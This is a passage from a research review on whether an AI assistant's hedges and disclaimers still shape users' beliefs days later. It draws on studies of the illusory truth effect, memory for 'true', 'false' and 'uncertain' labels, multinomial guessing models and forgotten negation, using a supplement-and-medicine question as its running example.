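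When an answer contained something to check, 28.7% of replies checked or challenged it. Checking and challenging were both generally more common after answers that expressed uncertainty. Of the eleven features studied, only uncertainty was more strongly associated with checking than with challenging across the whole data set. The difference was small, and it was clearest in conversations about technical problems.

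This is the best evidence that hedges affect people outside experiments, but it can't show that the hedges caused the checking. A difficult question may both make an assistant hedge and make its user ask for more. The data also miss anyone who looked something up in another tab or stopped replying. A user who replies "are you sure?" is asking the assistant to reassess its own claim, and its answer may drop the hedge without adding any evidence.

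The Chinese-language study *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025), whose title means "Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction", varied how much uncertainty a language model expressed while 547 people talked with it about the same controversial scientific topic. When the model expressed high uncertainty, people trusted the information and its source less, saw more risk and less benefit, and had longer conversations with more turns. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park found a similar tendency to investigate. Their participants opened the cited source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others, but there were only six participants, so the size of that difference is unreliable.

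Further investigation could make a user more or less likely to remember the hedge. Someone who spends five more turns on whether the supplement interferes has more chances to learn that the evidence is thin, but also reads more about the interference, some of it probably without hedges.

### General disclaimers

The evidence that general disclaimers work is weak. *Always Check Important Information!* describes three experiments on how disclaimers affect people's views of AI-written scientific texts and their authors. The type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text and only minor effects on how they perceived the author.

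In the first of these experiments, people found a text less credible when it presented information evaluatively rather than neutrally. Whether a disclaimer described AI's strengths or its limitations did not affect the text's credibility. In the third, a basic disclaimer had no more effect than no disclaimer. Disclaimers about either strengths or limitations raised ratings of credibility, presumably the author's, since views of the text did not change. Describing AI's limitations may have made it seem more candid.

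*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a similar comment from a small survey on disclaimers. One respondent wrote that the notice made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which raised their confidence in it. The survey covered 52 people, mostly highly educated, and found no reliable effect of where the disclaimer appeared. It also asked people how much "the disclaimer" had influenced them. Those who had seen a text with no disclaimer gave an average of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 among those who had seen one. Much of the influence people report evidently doesn't come from reading a disclaimer, so these self-reports are a weak measure of its effect.

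*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle AI errors and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches covered. In one randomised trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, 400 people worked on logic problems and estimated quantities from images. A standing disclaimer, like two other measures, made them rely less on wrong advice in at least some conditions. It generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad, and in some conditions people grew more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

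In a third experiment in the review, the one most relevant to how hedges differ from disclaimers, a warning about AI as a source made people trust AI less in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims an AI had written. People can evidently believe that AI makes mistakes and still accept a specific claim from it. So a user who still remembers the disclaimer two weeks later may doubt the supplement no more than one who has forgotten it.

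More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite work in which describing where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Like an informative hedge, such a description lets users know which answers to doubt. But the evidence that hedges work better than disclaimers comes mostly from comparing separate experiments with different tasks and measures. A direct comparison would show the same people the same answers, some with a hedge on the doubtful claim and some with a notice at the bottom of the screen.

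### What the experiments measured, and when

Blanchard and colleagues argue that researchers often conflate skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong. Verification is checking it, whether or not the check finds an error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision. A user can be skeptical of the supplement claim without checking it, or can check it, miss the error and rely on it anyway.

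The reviewers classify all 18 of the studies they cover as examining reliance, six as examining verification, and only two as examining skepticism. This matters for memory because skepticism is the part that users would have to remember. If a hedge makes someone reject an answer, the experiment records less reliance, but not whether the person thinks "that claim is doubtful", "that assistant is unreliable" or "I'd rather look it up myself". Those thoughts could fade at different rates.

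No study in this group appears to have tested its participants again after a delay. Steyvers's participants gave their estimates while each answer was in front of them. Kim's experiment took a median of 20.5 minutes. Biswas and Lin looked at the next message. The review describes none of its 18 studies as bringing people back later.

The closest thing to a memory question came at the end of Kim's experiment, when participants who had seen hedges explained when and why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of 186 people, 102 attributed it to the system's difficulty with a particular question, such as finding conflicting information. But the question mentioned that the system had expressed uncertainty, so they didn't need to remember that it had. Nobody asked them which of the eight answers had hedges, which would have tested their memory after about twenty minutes.

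## Does a hedge still affect belief days later?

Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI assistant's hedges still affect belief days later. The closest delayed test of an AI system is *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). Some participants went through a witness interview with a language-model chatbot, while others had a pre-scripted chatbot, a survey or, in the control group, no such questioning. A week later, average confidence in false memories was 1.12 on the study's scale for the language-model group, versus 0.79 for the pre-scripted chatbot group and 0.68 for the control group. The control group's confidence in false memories had risen during the week, perhaps because the first round of questions had made the false details familiar. So an AI system's words can still affect beliefs a week later, but the study did not vary hedges.

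The evidence on hedges comes from experiments with trivia statements and spontaneous conversation, which suggest that people who read a doubtful claim usually end up believing it more than if they had never seen it. A hedge seems to reduce that increase in belief, but its effect probably shrinks within days.

### "Impossible" two days ago

Stanley and colleagues came closest to testing this. In four of their studies, people read statements with a qualifier attached, a word such as "likely" or "improbable" that indicates how probable the statement is. Two days later, they rated the truth of those statements, mixed with new ones. The first study used qualifiers with opposite meanings, such as "certain" and "impossible". In the other three, every qualifier cast doubt. In all four studies, people rated the earlier statements as more likely to be true than the new ones, even though the researchers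 had in effect told them to disbelieve many of the earlier ones.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the qualifier. Someone who reads that a supplement "probably interferes" with a medicine should believe the claim more than someone who has read nothing, so a higher rating is what the assistant intended, but someone who reads that interference is "improbable" should believe it less. In the studies where every qualifier cast doubt, people's beliefs therefore moved in the wrong direction, not just too far.

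Most hedges in assistants' answers, such as "I think" or "might", weakly support the claim. But assistants also cast doubt on claims, as in "it's unlikely that this supplement is safe with your medicine". If that sentence affects belief the way Stanley's statements did, then two days later the user will find "this supplement is safe with your medicine" more believable than if they had never asked.

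Stanley and colleagues ran three more studies, which suggested that the effect did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers. A user might therefore remember that the assistant called a claim unlikely and still rate it as truer for having read it.

### Truer than new, but as true as a plain statement?

The paper's subtitle is *Qualifying Language Does Not Influence Later Truth Judgments*, which is a stronger conclusion than a comparison with new statements can support. Let r be the rise in belief that comes from having read a claim before, and k the part of the hedge's effect that remains when people rate the claim. Then

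rating of a hedged claim − rating of a new claim = r − k

Stanley's results mean that r was larger than k after two days, but k could still have been well above zero. Measuring k also requires claims that people first read without a hedge. The "certain" statements in the first study are a partial substitute, because a reader who had forgotten or ignored the qualifiers would rate "certain" and "impossible" statements alike. But "certain" is itself a qualifier, and people may not treat a "certain" statement the way they treat a plain one.

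The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues of 182 studies with 31,184 participants gives a rough estimate of both quantities. It measures the truth effect with g, the gap between the average ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The average g was 0.37 after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time.

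The truth effect, the increase in belief that comes from repetition, was g = 0.43 for statements that people first read with no indication of whether they were true. Qualifiers that cast doubt, such as "it is unlikely that", lowered the effect by 0.57. Subtracting the second figure from the first implies that people would believe a doubted statement slightly less than a new one, but Stanley and colleagues found that people believed it more.

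The conflict may not be real. The figure for qualifiers comes from an exploratory analysis of only seven results, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.87, so k could easily be smaller than r. Timing may also matter, but Ye and colleagues had too few results to test whether qualifiers lose their effect over longer delays. If k shrinks faster than r, a hedge could outweigh the truth effect within the hour but be weaker than it after two days. At delays of two days to a week, the average truth effect was 0.36. If Stanley's statements gained about that much, less than 0.36 of the qualifiers' effect was left, even though the qualifiers included words as strong as "improbable" and "impossible".

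The rating after two days also doesn't show how people reacted on the first day. "Impossible" probably lowered belief when people read it, as "I'm not sure" lowered reliance on the AI in Zhou's experiments, but its effect could have been weak from the start.

General warnings were less effective than qualifiers in the meta-analysis. The truth effect was 0.34 when researchers had warned people before the first reading that some statements might be false, and 0.44 when they had not. The difference was not statistically reliable after controlling for other features of the studies. Disclaimers had a similarly weak effect, although the outcome here was belief in particular statements that had become familiar.

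### Why a claim seems truer the second time

Most researchers explain the truth effect at least partly by fluency, the ease with which people process something. When a user reads that the supplement interferes with the medicine, the sentence leaves a trace in memory. If a friend or a web page later repeats the claim, the user processes it more easily and takes that ease as a sign that the claim is true. This habit is usually sensible, because people come across true statements more often than false ones. But a single reading of a hedged sentence can produce the same ease. "The supplement probably interferes with your medicine" contains all the words of the plain claim, so reading it makes the plain claim easier to process.

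In *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh describe three kinds of evidence people use to decide whether a claim is true. They lean towards accepting new claims because most claims they meet are true. They go by feelings, such as ease of processing. They can also check whether the claim fits the facts and sources they remember, but they do not always do so. A remembered hedge would belong to this third kind of evidence. This would explain how Stanley's effect could occur in people who remembered the qualifiers, if they relied on the feeling of ease instead of consulting them.

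Zhang and Schwarz, in *Truth from familiar turns of phrase*, list other evidence that people believe claims more when they are easier to process. People find a claim more believable when its print stands out clearly from the background, when it rhymes, or when the speaker's accent is easy to follow. Seeing only the topic "a hen's body temperature" can make people more willing to accept a specific figure for it later. Reading that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open can even make people more willing to accept that they sleep with their eyes closed. It is therefore not surprising that reading a claim with "improbable" in front can also make people more willing to accept it.

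Their own experiments used statements that participants had never seen. In a collection of about six billion words of online news, "more than" tends to come before large numbers and "less than" before small ones. The researchers gave 329 people claims, for example that gases make up more than 80% of the solar system's mass. The number in each claim was the median guess from an earlier group, so about half of the participants should have accepted "more than" and about half "less than". Participants accepted the claims more often when the wording followed the usual pairing. The effect remained in a further study when the researchers told people that the number was arbitrary and came from their own zip code, which is a better reason to ignore a number than most hedges give.

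Another explanation, referential theory, is that reading a statement strengthens the links in memory between the things it mentions. The supplement and the medicine become more closely connected, and the claim about them feels more coherent. Ye and colleagues suggest that the link could become negative if the reader judges the claim false while reading it. In that case, a strong hedge might protect readers who stop to think about it but do little for those who skim. The crocodile result is hard to reconcile with one version of this theory, in which repetition makes a statement seem truer only if its meaning stays the same.

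Ease alone does not produce the effect, however. In *"Questioning" the truth effect*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) showed 100 Americans 20 little-known claims for two and a half seconds each, then had them rate the truth of those claims and 20 new ones from 1 to 6. Half saw everything as statements, such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia", and half saw everything as questions. Repetition raised the ratings of the statements by 0.87 standard deviations. The rise for questions was 0.24, which could have been chance.

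People rated repeated claims in about 4.0 seconds and new ones in about 4.8, and the time they saved did not depend on whether they were reading statements or questions. The repeated questions were apparently as easy to read as the repeated statements, but people treated that ease as weaker evidence of truth. Response time is only a rough measure of ease, but the result suggests that wording can change how people interpret familiarity. Mattavelli and colleagues argue that repetition is a good sign of truth among assertions and a poorer one among questions.

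In the second experiment, with 325 people, one group first saw the claims as questions and later rated them as statements, much like a user who reads a hedged answer and later meets the plain claim. The truth effect was much smaller for this group than for people who saw only statements, but it did not disappear. In the third experiment, each of 235 people saw some claims as statements and others as questions, and the truth effect was again much smaller for the questions. So the questions did not reduce the effect only by making people generally doubtful.

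Bibyk, Fazio and Watson, in *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences*, found something similar for speech. Hesitations affected how true listeners thought a sentence was, and so did a rising, uncertain intonation in otherwise fluent sentences. The intonation result suggests that listeners were judging the speaker's certainty, not just responding to how hard the sentence was to process. The effect was limited to the sentences delivered with uncertainty. In Kim's study, by contrast, first-person hedges seemed to make people warier of the AI's unhedged answers as well.

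People's expectations about a source can also change how they interpret familiarity. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* cites work in which telling people that a large share of the statements were false greatly reduced the truth effect. When researchers told people that all the statements were false, people took familiarity as a sign of falsehood. An assistant is wrong often enough to justify some suspicion, though far from always. To apply that suspicion, the user would have to recognise that the claim's familiarity came from the assistant.

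Users of assistants are probably more susceptible to the truth effect than these general results suggest. *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects* notes that people rely on repetition most when they lack relevant knowledge or have trouble retrieving it, and people often ask an assistant for those reasons. In the meta-analysis, the truth effect was at least as large for paraphrases as for exact repetitions, though only 16 results involved paraphrases.

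Belief can also spread to claims that nobody stated. In one experiment in *Illusory implications*, researchers presented false statements to some people as facts and to others as part of a quiz. The quiz group later became more inclined to believe claims that followed from the statements and less inclined to believe claims that contradicted them. If hedged claims work the same way, a user who reads that one herbal supplement might interfere with a medicine could become warier of a related supplement that the assistant never mentioned. The user would have inferred that second belief, so there would be no hedge on it to remember.

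### What time does to the claim and to the doubt

The rise in belief from having read a claim fades slowly. Ye and colleagues' averages by delay are:

| Time between first reading and rating | Truth effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| Minutes to a day | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two days to a week | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| More than a week | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 |

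These figures come from different studies with different materials, so small differences between rows mean little. In *The trajectory of truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr tested the same question within a single project, immediately and after a day, a week and a month. The truth effect appeared each time and shrank as the delay grew. Across all four delays, the average rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones.

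No comparable series of tests exists for hedges, but one exists for thinking about whether a claim is true, which hedges are supposed to encourage. When people judged the truth of statements at the first reading, the later truth effect was only 0.10, compared with 0.47 when they just read or listened. Ye and colleagues report that this protection appears mainly when the test follows soon after, and that it fades after about two days. It fades even when researchers account for how well people remember the statements.

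People who had judged a statement for themselves lost most of the benefit within days, which is evidence against the possibility that a user can forget the word "probably" but keep the cautious judgement it led to. But they were judging obscure trivia, often in a few seconds, and had no reason to care about the answer. A user who decides to ask a pharmacist about a supplement has made a judgement that matters to them, and may remember it much better. Someone who looked the claim up, as many of Kim's participants did, has also read further evidence, and each page may have repeated the claim or cast doubt on it.

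In *The illusory certainty*, repetition also made people more confident in their judgements, whether or not the statements were true. People sorted statements by topic, then judged one set of statements as true or false ten minutes later and a different set after a week, rating their confidence from 1 to 6 after each judgement. This matters for hedges at least as much as the truth ratings do, since "interferes" and "probably interferes" differ in confidence. Mattavelli and colleagues found that repetition raised certainty less for questions than for statements, so doubtful wording may also limit the rise in confidence, at least at first.

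Trivia suits these experiments because few people know the answers, but it is unlike most of what people ask assistants. The meta-analysis found a truth effect of 0.47 for marketing claims and opinions, based on only 12 results, which is similar to the 0.41 for ordinary statements. The effect for news headlines was much smaller, at 0.17. Ye and colleagues suggest that the format of social media posts may make readers wary. Mattavelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which repetition did not make news headlines seem truer when people had first seen them as questions. The participants already knew whether those headlines were true, so they didn't have to rely on familiarity. People reading an assistant's answer about an unfamiliar medicine have neither that knowledge nor a format that makes them wary.

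### Remembering a hedged detail and keeping it to oneself

Hedges can also affect whether people repeat a claim they remember. In *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling*, Liu and Fox Tree (2012) studied how people recalled precise quantities heard in spontaneous speech, some with a hedge, some with the word "like", and some with neither. In the first experiment, listeners retold what they had heard to another person and were less likely to mention the hedged quantities than the others. In the second, listeners answered questions on their own and remembered the hedged quantities better than those with "like".

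These results fit together if the hedge affected what people chose to say more than what they remembered. Someone retelling a conversation chooses which details to pass on, and can easily drop a number the original speaker was unsure of. When asked for the number directly, they give it if they can. Marsh (2007) argues more generally in *Retelling Is Not the Same as Recalling* that what people say in conversation depends on their goals and audience, while laboratory memory tests require them to be complete and accurate. Harris and McDermott (2025) likewise note in *The effect of social retelling on event recall* that people telling a story socially often speak less factually than they would if they were trying to recall it accurately.

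In the supplement case, a user chatting about their week might not mention the interaction because the assistant seemed unsure of it, but might well bring it up if a friend asked directly what they knew about the supplement. So a user's silence about a hedged claim is poor evidence that they have forgotten it.

The second experiment compared hedges with "like", so it does not show that people remember hedged details better than plain ones. "Like" may have made details harder to remember, or led listeners to treat them as unimportant. People remembered the hedged quantities better, but they might have done so without recalling that the speaker was unsure about them. The first experiment is better evidence that the doubt was still having an effect, because listeners held back the hedged details in particular.

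Leaving a detail out of a retelling may weaken the memory of it over time. Marsh argues that the details people choose to retell get extra practice, which affects what they remember later. If users repeat an answer's plain claims but leave out a hedged one because nobody asks about it, they would practice only the plain claims. The hedge would then protect them because they would gradually forget the whole hedged claim.

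Users may forget the doubt before they forget the claim. A user who didn't repeat a claim on the first day because it seemed shaky might repeat it two weeks later because it now seems familiar. Researchers could test this by asking the same kind of listeners to retell a conversation again after two weeks and counting how many hedged details they now include.

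## Is "uncertain" harder to remember than "true" or "false"?

"Uncertain" is usually harder to remember than "true" or "false", though the size of the gap depends on the material. In the clearest experiment, people studied trivia statements labelled "true", "false" or "uncertain", and remembered the "uncertain" label about half as often as the other two. With invented vocabulary, people remembered "uncertain" about as poorly as "false". Nearly all of these studies tested people within a single session, so they show how well people take in that a claim is uncertain, but provide little evidence about how well they remember it over the following weeks.

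People can remember a doubt without taking it into account. Stanley and colleagues' participants seemed to find doubtful statements truer on a second reading whether or not they remembered the qualifiers. But a user who has forgotten the doubt about the supplement can't pass it on to a friend.

### Two accounts of truth tags

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) describes two accounts of how people tag statements, named after Descartes and Spinoza. It compares the mind to a library that has to separate fiction from non-fiction. The librarian could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else. Tagging only the novels would be less work, but a newly arrived novel would then look like non-fiction until someone read it.

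In the Cartesian model, people can understand an idea without believing or disbelieving it, and they tag it "true" or "false" once they have judged it. In the Spinozan model, people accept every idea as they understand it and then tag the ones they reject as "false", so any idea without a tag counts as true.

Neither model has a tag for "uncertain", so each model's prediction for a hedged claim depends on what the reader does with the hedge. A Spinozan user who reads that the supplement probably interferes with the medicine can either reject the claim and tag it "false" or leave it untagged. If the claim is untagged, it looks exactly like a plain claim in memory, and the doubt can't fade over two weeks because the user never stored it.

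A Cartesian user can also leave the claim untagged, which in this model amounts to a kind of doubt. Asked two weeks later, this user should say that they don't know whether the supplement interferes. Someone who had read a plain claim without judging it, or who had forgotten its "true" tag, would give the same answer. The user has also lost the information, conveyed by "probably", that interference was more likely than not. People might instead store an "uncertain" tag, which neither model includes, and could then forget it like any other tag.

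Gilbert and colleagues tested the models by distracting people. If only falsehoods need a tag, a distraction during tagging should make people mistake false statements for true ones, without affecting true statements. Thirty-five students read 28 statements such as "a twyrin is a doctor", supposedly translated from Hopi. Most were followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button. The tone cut correct answers about false statements from 55% to 35%, while correct answers about true statements were 55% without the tone and 58% with it. This fits the Spinozan model, though each student saw only two interrupted false statements.

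In a second experiment, women watched videos of smiling men and learned, before or after each smile, whether the man was really happy. Distraction cut correct answers about the insincere smiles from 65% to 35%, whether the women learned of the insincerity before or after. By analogy, "I'm not sure, but" at the start of an answer might protect a distracted reader no better than "though I'm not sure" at the end. But the experiment had usable data from only 18 people, so it could easily have missed an effect of timing. *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* extended the work to decisions in 1993, finding that distracted people believed false information about a criminal defendant and used it when choosing a sentence.

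### Separating memory from guessing

Guessing could produce the same results without any Spinozan tags. Someone who remembers a statement but not its label still has to answer, and "true" is a sensible guess because most of what people hear is true. Distraction would make people forget more labels and so guess "true" more often. This would lower their scores on false statements and could hide a loss of memory for the labels on true ones.

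Gilbert and colleagues considered this objection and found that when people mistook a new statement for an old one, they more often thought it had been false than true. People might also have answered more slowly about interrupted statements if they were unsure, but they did not. However, the first result concerns statements that people had never seen, and the objection is mainly about statements that people recognise without remembering the label.

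Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, found that distraction increased "true" answers only when people had to choose between "true" and "false". The increase disappeared when they could also answer "unsure". So for users of assistants, the form of a later question matters. If a friend asks "does it interfere, yes or no?", a user who remembers the claim but not its status may well say yes, but might say "I'm not sure" if the question allowed it.

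To estimate memory and guessing separately, researchers use a multinomial model, which breaks an answer into steps and gives each step a probability. Berres and colleagues used one for pictures on the left or right of a screen. The version for truth labels has three labels instead of two sides. For a statement labelled "uncertain", the chance that a person later calls it "uncertain" is

P("uncertain") = D[d + (1 − d)a] + (1 − D)bg

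As in Berres and colleagues' model, D stands for recognising the statement, d for then remembering its label, and a, b and g for guessing.

Suppose d is as low as 0.15 for the statements people recognise, and people who forget the label guess "true" half the time and "uncertain" and "false" a quarter of the time each. They would then answer "true" for 0.85 × 0.5, or 42.5%, of the uncertain statements, "uncertain" for 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25, or about 36%, and "false" for the remaining 21%. "True" would be the most common answer even though it is always a guess, and more than half of the correct "uncertain" answers would also be guesses.

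Researchers can't observe d directly, so they estimate it from people's mistakes. A person who calls a "true" statement "uncertain" can't be remembering the label, so these errors show how often people guess "uncertain". People's answers to statements that are new in the test show how often they guess that a statement is old. Researchers then fit the model by choosing the value of d that best explains the correct answers that guessing can't account for.

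### How well people remember "uncertain"

In 2013, Nadarevic and Erdfelder had people read trivia statements from three men. Hans's statements were all true, Paul's were all false, and Fritz's were half true and half false. Their 2019 paper, *More evidence against the Spinozan model*, reports that people who learned this beforehand were better at remembering which statements came from Hans and Paul than people who knew only the names. They did equally well for Hans and Paul, but much worse for Fritz. Fritz's name was no harder to learn than the others, so they probably did worse because his statements were uncertain.

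The 2019 paper replaced the men with labels and added a distraction. In the first experiment, 65 students memorised the status of trivia statements for an imaginary quiz show. A statement such as "Manama is the capital of Bahrain" appeared for three seconds, then its label for another three. For about half the students, a picture of a woman or a boy interrupted the label, and they had to press the matching key. After 20 minutes of Sudoku, everyone took a memory test.

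Without distraction, students chose the right label for 80% of the uncertain statements they recognised, close to the 85% for true statements and 89% for false ones. But much of that 80% was guesswork, because students who had forgotten a label guessed "uncertain" 66% of the time. After correcting for guessing, the model's estimate of memory for the label (d) was 0.43 for "uncertain", compared with 0.83 for "true" and 0.87 for "false".

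Distraction lowered memory for both "true" and "false". This contradicts the Spinozan model, in which true statements have no tag to lose. Distraction did not change d for "uncertain", but distracted students guessed "true" more often, 23% of the time instead of 13%. Multiplying these rates by the share of forgotten labels implies that distracted students would have recalled about 13% of the recognised uncertain statements as true, compared with 7% for students who weren't distracted. The 13% is far below the 42.5% in the invented example.

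The second experiment tested 86 people on "Hopi" translations like those of Gilbert and colleagues, straight after the study phase. People remembered all the labels poorly, with d at 0.42 for "true", 0.23 for "false" and 0.20 for "uncertain". Distracted people did nearly as badly as the people in the invented example. By the model's estimates, they would have recalled about 33% of the recognised uncertain statements as true and 43% as uncertain.

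This experiment also shows why the correction for guessing matters. In the uncorrected scores, distraction hurt memory only for "false", just as Gilbert and colleagues had found. After the correction, distraction lowered memory for "true" and had no reliable effect on memory for "false". The uncorrected scores were misleading because distracted people guessed "true" more often, which made up for their poorer memory of which statements were true.

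Nadarevic and Erdfelder conclude that people can tag statements in memory as either true or false, but do so only when the tag is useful. In a quiz, knowing that an answer is wrong helps to rule it out. In a language lesson, knowing that a "monishna" is not a star is almost useless, so people concentrated on the true translations. On this account, a user who is about to buy the supplement would have a reason to remember the assistant's doubt, but a user who came across the same claim while asking about sleep would not.

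Two later experiments used the same kind of model but replaced "uncertain" with no verdict at all. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, showed 208 people claims about invented products. Some had a green "true" badge, some a red "false" badge, and some no badge, which meant that nobody had checked them. In *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, 328 people saw statements followed by "true", "false" or a question mark, which stood for no feedback. The estimates of d from these experiments are:

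| Material and condition | "True" | "False" | No clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full attention | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.43 ("uncertain") |
| Trivia, distracted | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 ("uncertain") |
| Invented vocabulary, full attention | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.20 ("uncertain") |
| Invented vocabulary, distracted | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 ("uncertain") |
| Advertising, most claims true | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.26 (no badge) |
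| Advertising, most claims false | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 (no badge) |
| Plausible statements | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.23 (question mark) |
| Implausible statements | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.43 (question mark) |

*Estimated chance of remembering a statement's status, given that the person recognises the statement.*

The last column is the lowest in every row, but the differences in the vocabulary experiment are small and could be due to chance when people were distracted. The lower four rows are also weaker evidence about hedges, because only the "uncertain" labels told people that the truth was in doubt. A claim without a badge gives people no label to remember, and a question mark in place of feedback is more like no feedback than like "I'm not sure".

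In the advertising experiment, people also remembered a claim better when its badge was the rarer kind, but they remembered the badge itself no better. If hedges have the same effect, then when an assistant seldom hedges, its hedged claims would stand out, and users might remember those claims especially well without remembering the hedges. This is speculative, because claims without a badge were also rare and people did not remember them any better.

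### What people assume when they have forgotten

In the trivia experiment, forgetting the label did little harm because people mostly guessed "uncertain". This was a reasonable guess. A student who couldn't remember a label could infer that "true" or "false" would probably have stuck. With the three labels equally common, the chance that a forgotten label was "uncertain" is the share of all forgotten labels that were "uncertain":

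0.57 / (0.17 + 0.13 + 0.57) = 0.66

The students guessed "uncertain" 66% of the time. The same calculation gives 50% for the distracted students, and 37% and 36% for the two groups in the vocabulary experiment. These three groups actually guessed "uncertain" 50%, 37% and 35% of the time. People did not need to do this calculation, and may have given each answer about as often as its label had appeared. Some may also have pressed "uncertain" to mean that they themselves were unsure. Either way, the experiment's design helped them keep the doubt.

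An assistant's user is in a different position, because most claims come without any hedge and a plain claim has no label to remember. Let h be the share of claims with a hedge. If a user recognises a claim but doesn't remember a hedge on it, the chance that it had one is

h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)]

Sadi and colleagues' figures imply that about 17% of ordinary answers had a hedge. If each answer counts as one claim and d is 0.43, as in the trivia experiment, a claim with no remembered hedge has about a 10% chance of having been hedged, so the best guess is that the assistant stated it plainly. A user who guessed "hedged" for 10% of such claims would remember about 49% of the recognised hedged claims as hedged and 51% as plain. With the d of 0.20 from the vocabulary experiment, about 69% would be remembered as plain.

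These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured d for an assistant's hedges. But they show that the same quality of memory can preserve doubt in a laboratory and lose it in a chat, because people make different assumptions in the two settings when memory fails.

The advertising experiment confirms that experience shapes these guesses. When three-quarters of the badges were "true", people guessing between "true" and "false" for a claim they recognised chose "true" 66% of the time, compared with 26% when three-quarters were "false". So a user who has mostly had good answers from an assistant will probably fill a gap in memory with "true".

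People also guess based on how plausible a statement sounds. The plausibility experiment used statements such as "Dubai is the city with the most skyscrapers", which sounds right but is false, and "In France, you can marry a dead person", which sounds wrong but is true. Its estimates imply that, of the statements with a question mark that people recognised, they would recall about 18% of the plausible ones and about 9% of the implausible ones as "true". People were also worse at remembering the question mark on plausible statements (0.23) than on implausible ones (0.43), although the first estimate is imprecise.

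This is unfortunate for users of assistants, since a language model's errors tend to sound plausible. Many people would readily believe that the supplement interferes with the medicine, so they may forget a warning about that claim more easily than a warning about one that already seems odd.

### Labels inside a story

The experiments so far used lists of unrelated statements, whereas an assistant's answer is connected text in which some sentences are stated with more certainty than others. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, came closer to this by marking sentences within a story. People read 40 sentences about an everyday event, such as friends having dinner. One font colour marked 30 of the sentences as true, and another marked the other 10 as false.

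In the study that tested memory for the labels, 248 people said whether each sentence had been true, false or not in the story. When the colours were easy to tell apart, the fitted model implies that a typical reader would correctly classify about 69% of the true sentences and 37% of the false ones. Readers were much more likely to misremember a false sentence as true than a true one as false. They were also about as confident in those mistakes as in their correct answers, so a user who forgets that a claim was doubtful may not realise it.

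No colour stood for "uncertain", and Antes and colleagues did not separate memory from guessing. Three-quarters of the sentences were true, so anyone who had forgotten a colour had good reason to guess "true". We therefore can't tell how many errors came from forgetting the doubt and how many from wrong guesses, but the result would be the same for someone relying on the story.

In a separate study, the colour labels made the story harder to remember. People who read it without labels recognised 80% of its sentences, compared with 73% to 75% for those who read it with labels. The group without labels was also more confident in its answers. Part of the loss was specific to the sentences labelled false, which readers may have set aside as irrelevant to the event. An assistant that marked the status of every sentence might similarly leave its users remembering less of the answer overall.

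Telling people that a label matters may not be enough to make them remember it. Ford and Nieznański (2025), in *The importance of truth*, gave 82 students statements with two labels each, "true" or "false" and "important" or "unimportant". The chance of remembering both labels together was about 0.42 for "true and important" and at most 0.06 for every other combination. Students seem to have prioritized true statements labelled "important", but the label did not have that effect on false ones. The study did not test "uncertain and important", which is what a hedge on a safety question conveys. The labels were also arbitrary, so the students had no real reason to care which statements were important.

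### Forgotten negation

Ford and Nieznański note that a "false" label may work like a "not" added from outside the sentence. Negation is the closest parallel to hedging in ordinary language, since "the supplement does not interfere" and "the supplement may interfere" both contain the claim and a small word that changes its status. A user who forgets the small word remembers "the supplement interferes" in both cases, which is the opposite of the first sentence and an overstatement of the second.

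People don't always need to remember a "false" tag to remember that a claim is false. Nadarevic and Erdfelder describe a study in which the Spinozan pattern appeared only for descriptions that say little when they are false. If it is false that someone walks barefoot to work, the reader learns almost nothing about how that person gets there, but if it is false that someone is liberal, the reader can infer that they are conservative. According to the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?*, people told that "Amy is liberal" is false remember that Amy is conservative. They have stored a new positive statement, so they don't need to remember a tag.

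"Not safe" can become "dangerous", but most hedged claims have no such replacement. No everyday word means "probably interferes", so the user has to remember the doubt along with the claim, just as they would have to remember the "doesn't" in "doesn't walk barefoot to work". If hedges work like negations in this respect, they should be among the qualifications people find hardest to remember.

Patson and Husband give some evidence on memory for small qualifying words after a delay. In their second experiment, 48 people read 120 very short stories and took a recognition test a day later. They noticed swaps between "some" and "all" only 53% to 54% of the time and accepted unchanged sentences about 50% to 52% of the time, so they were close to guessing. They noticed changes to "none" 70% to 74% of the time. In an experiment with no overnight delay, people noticed 59% to 63% of the swaps and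 89% of the changes to "none".

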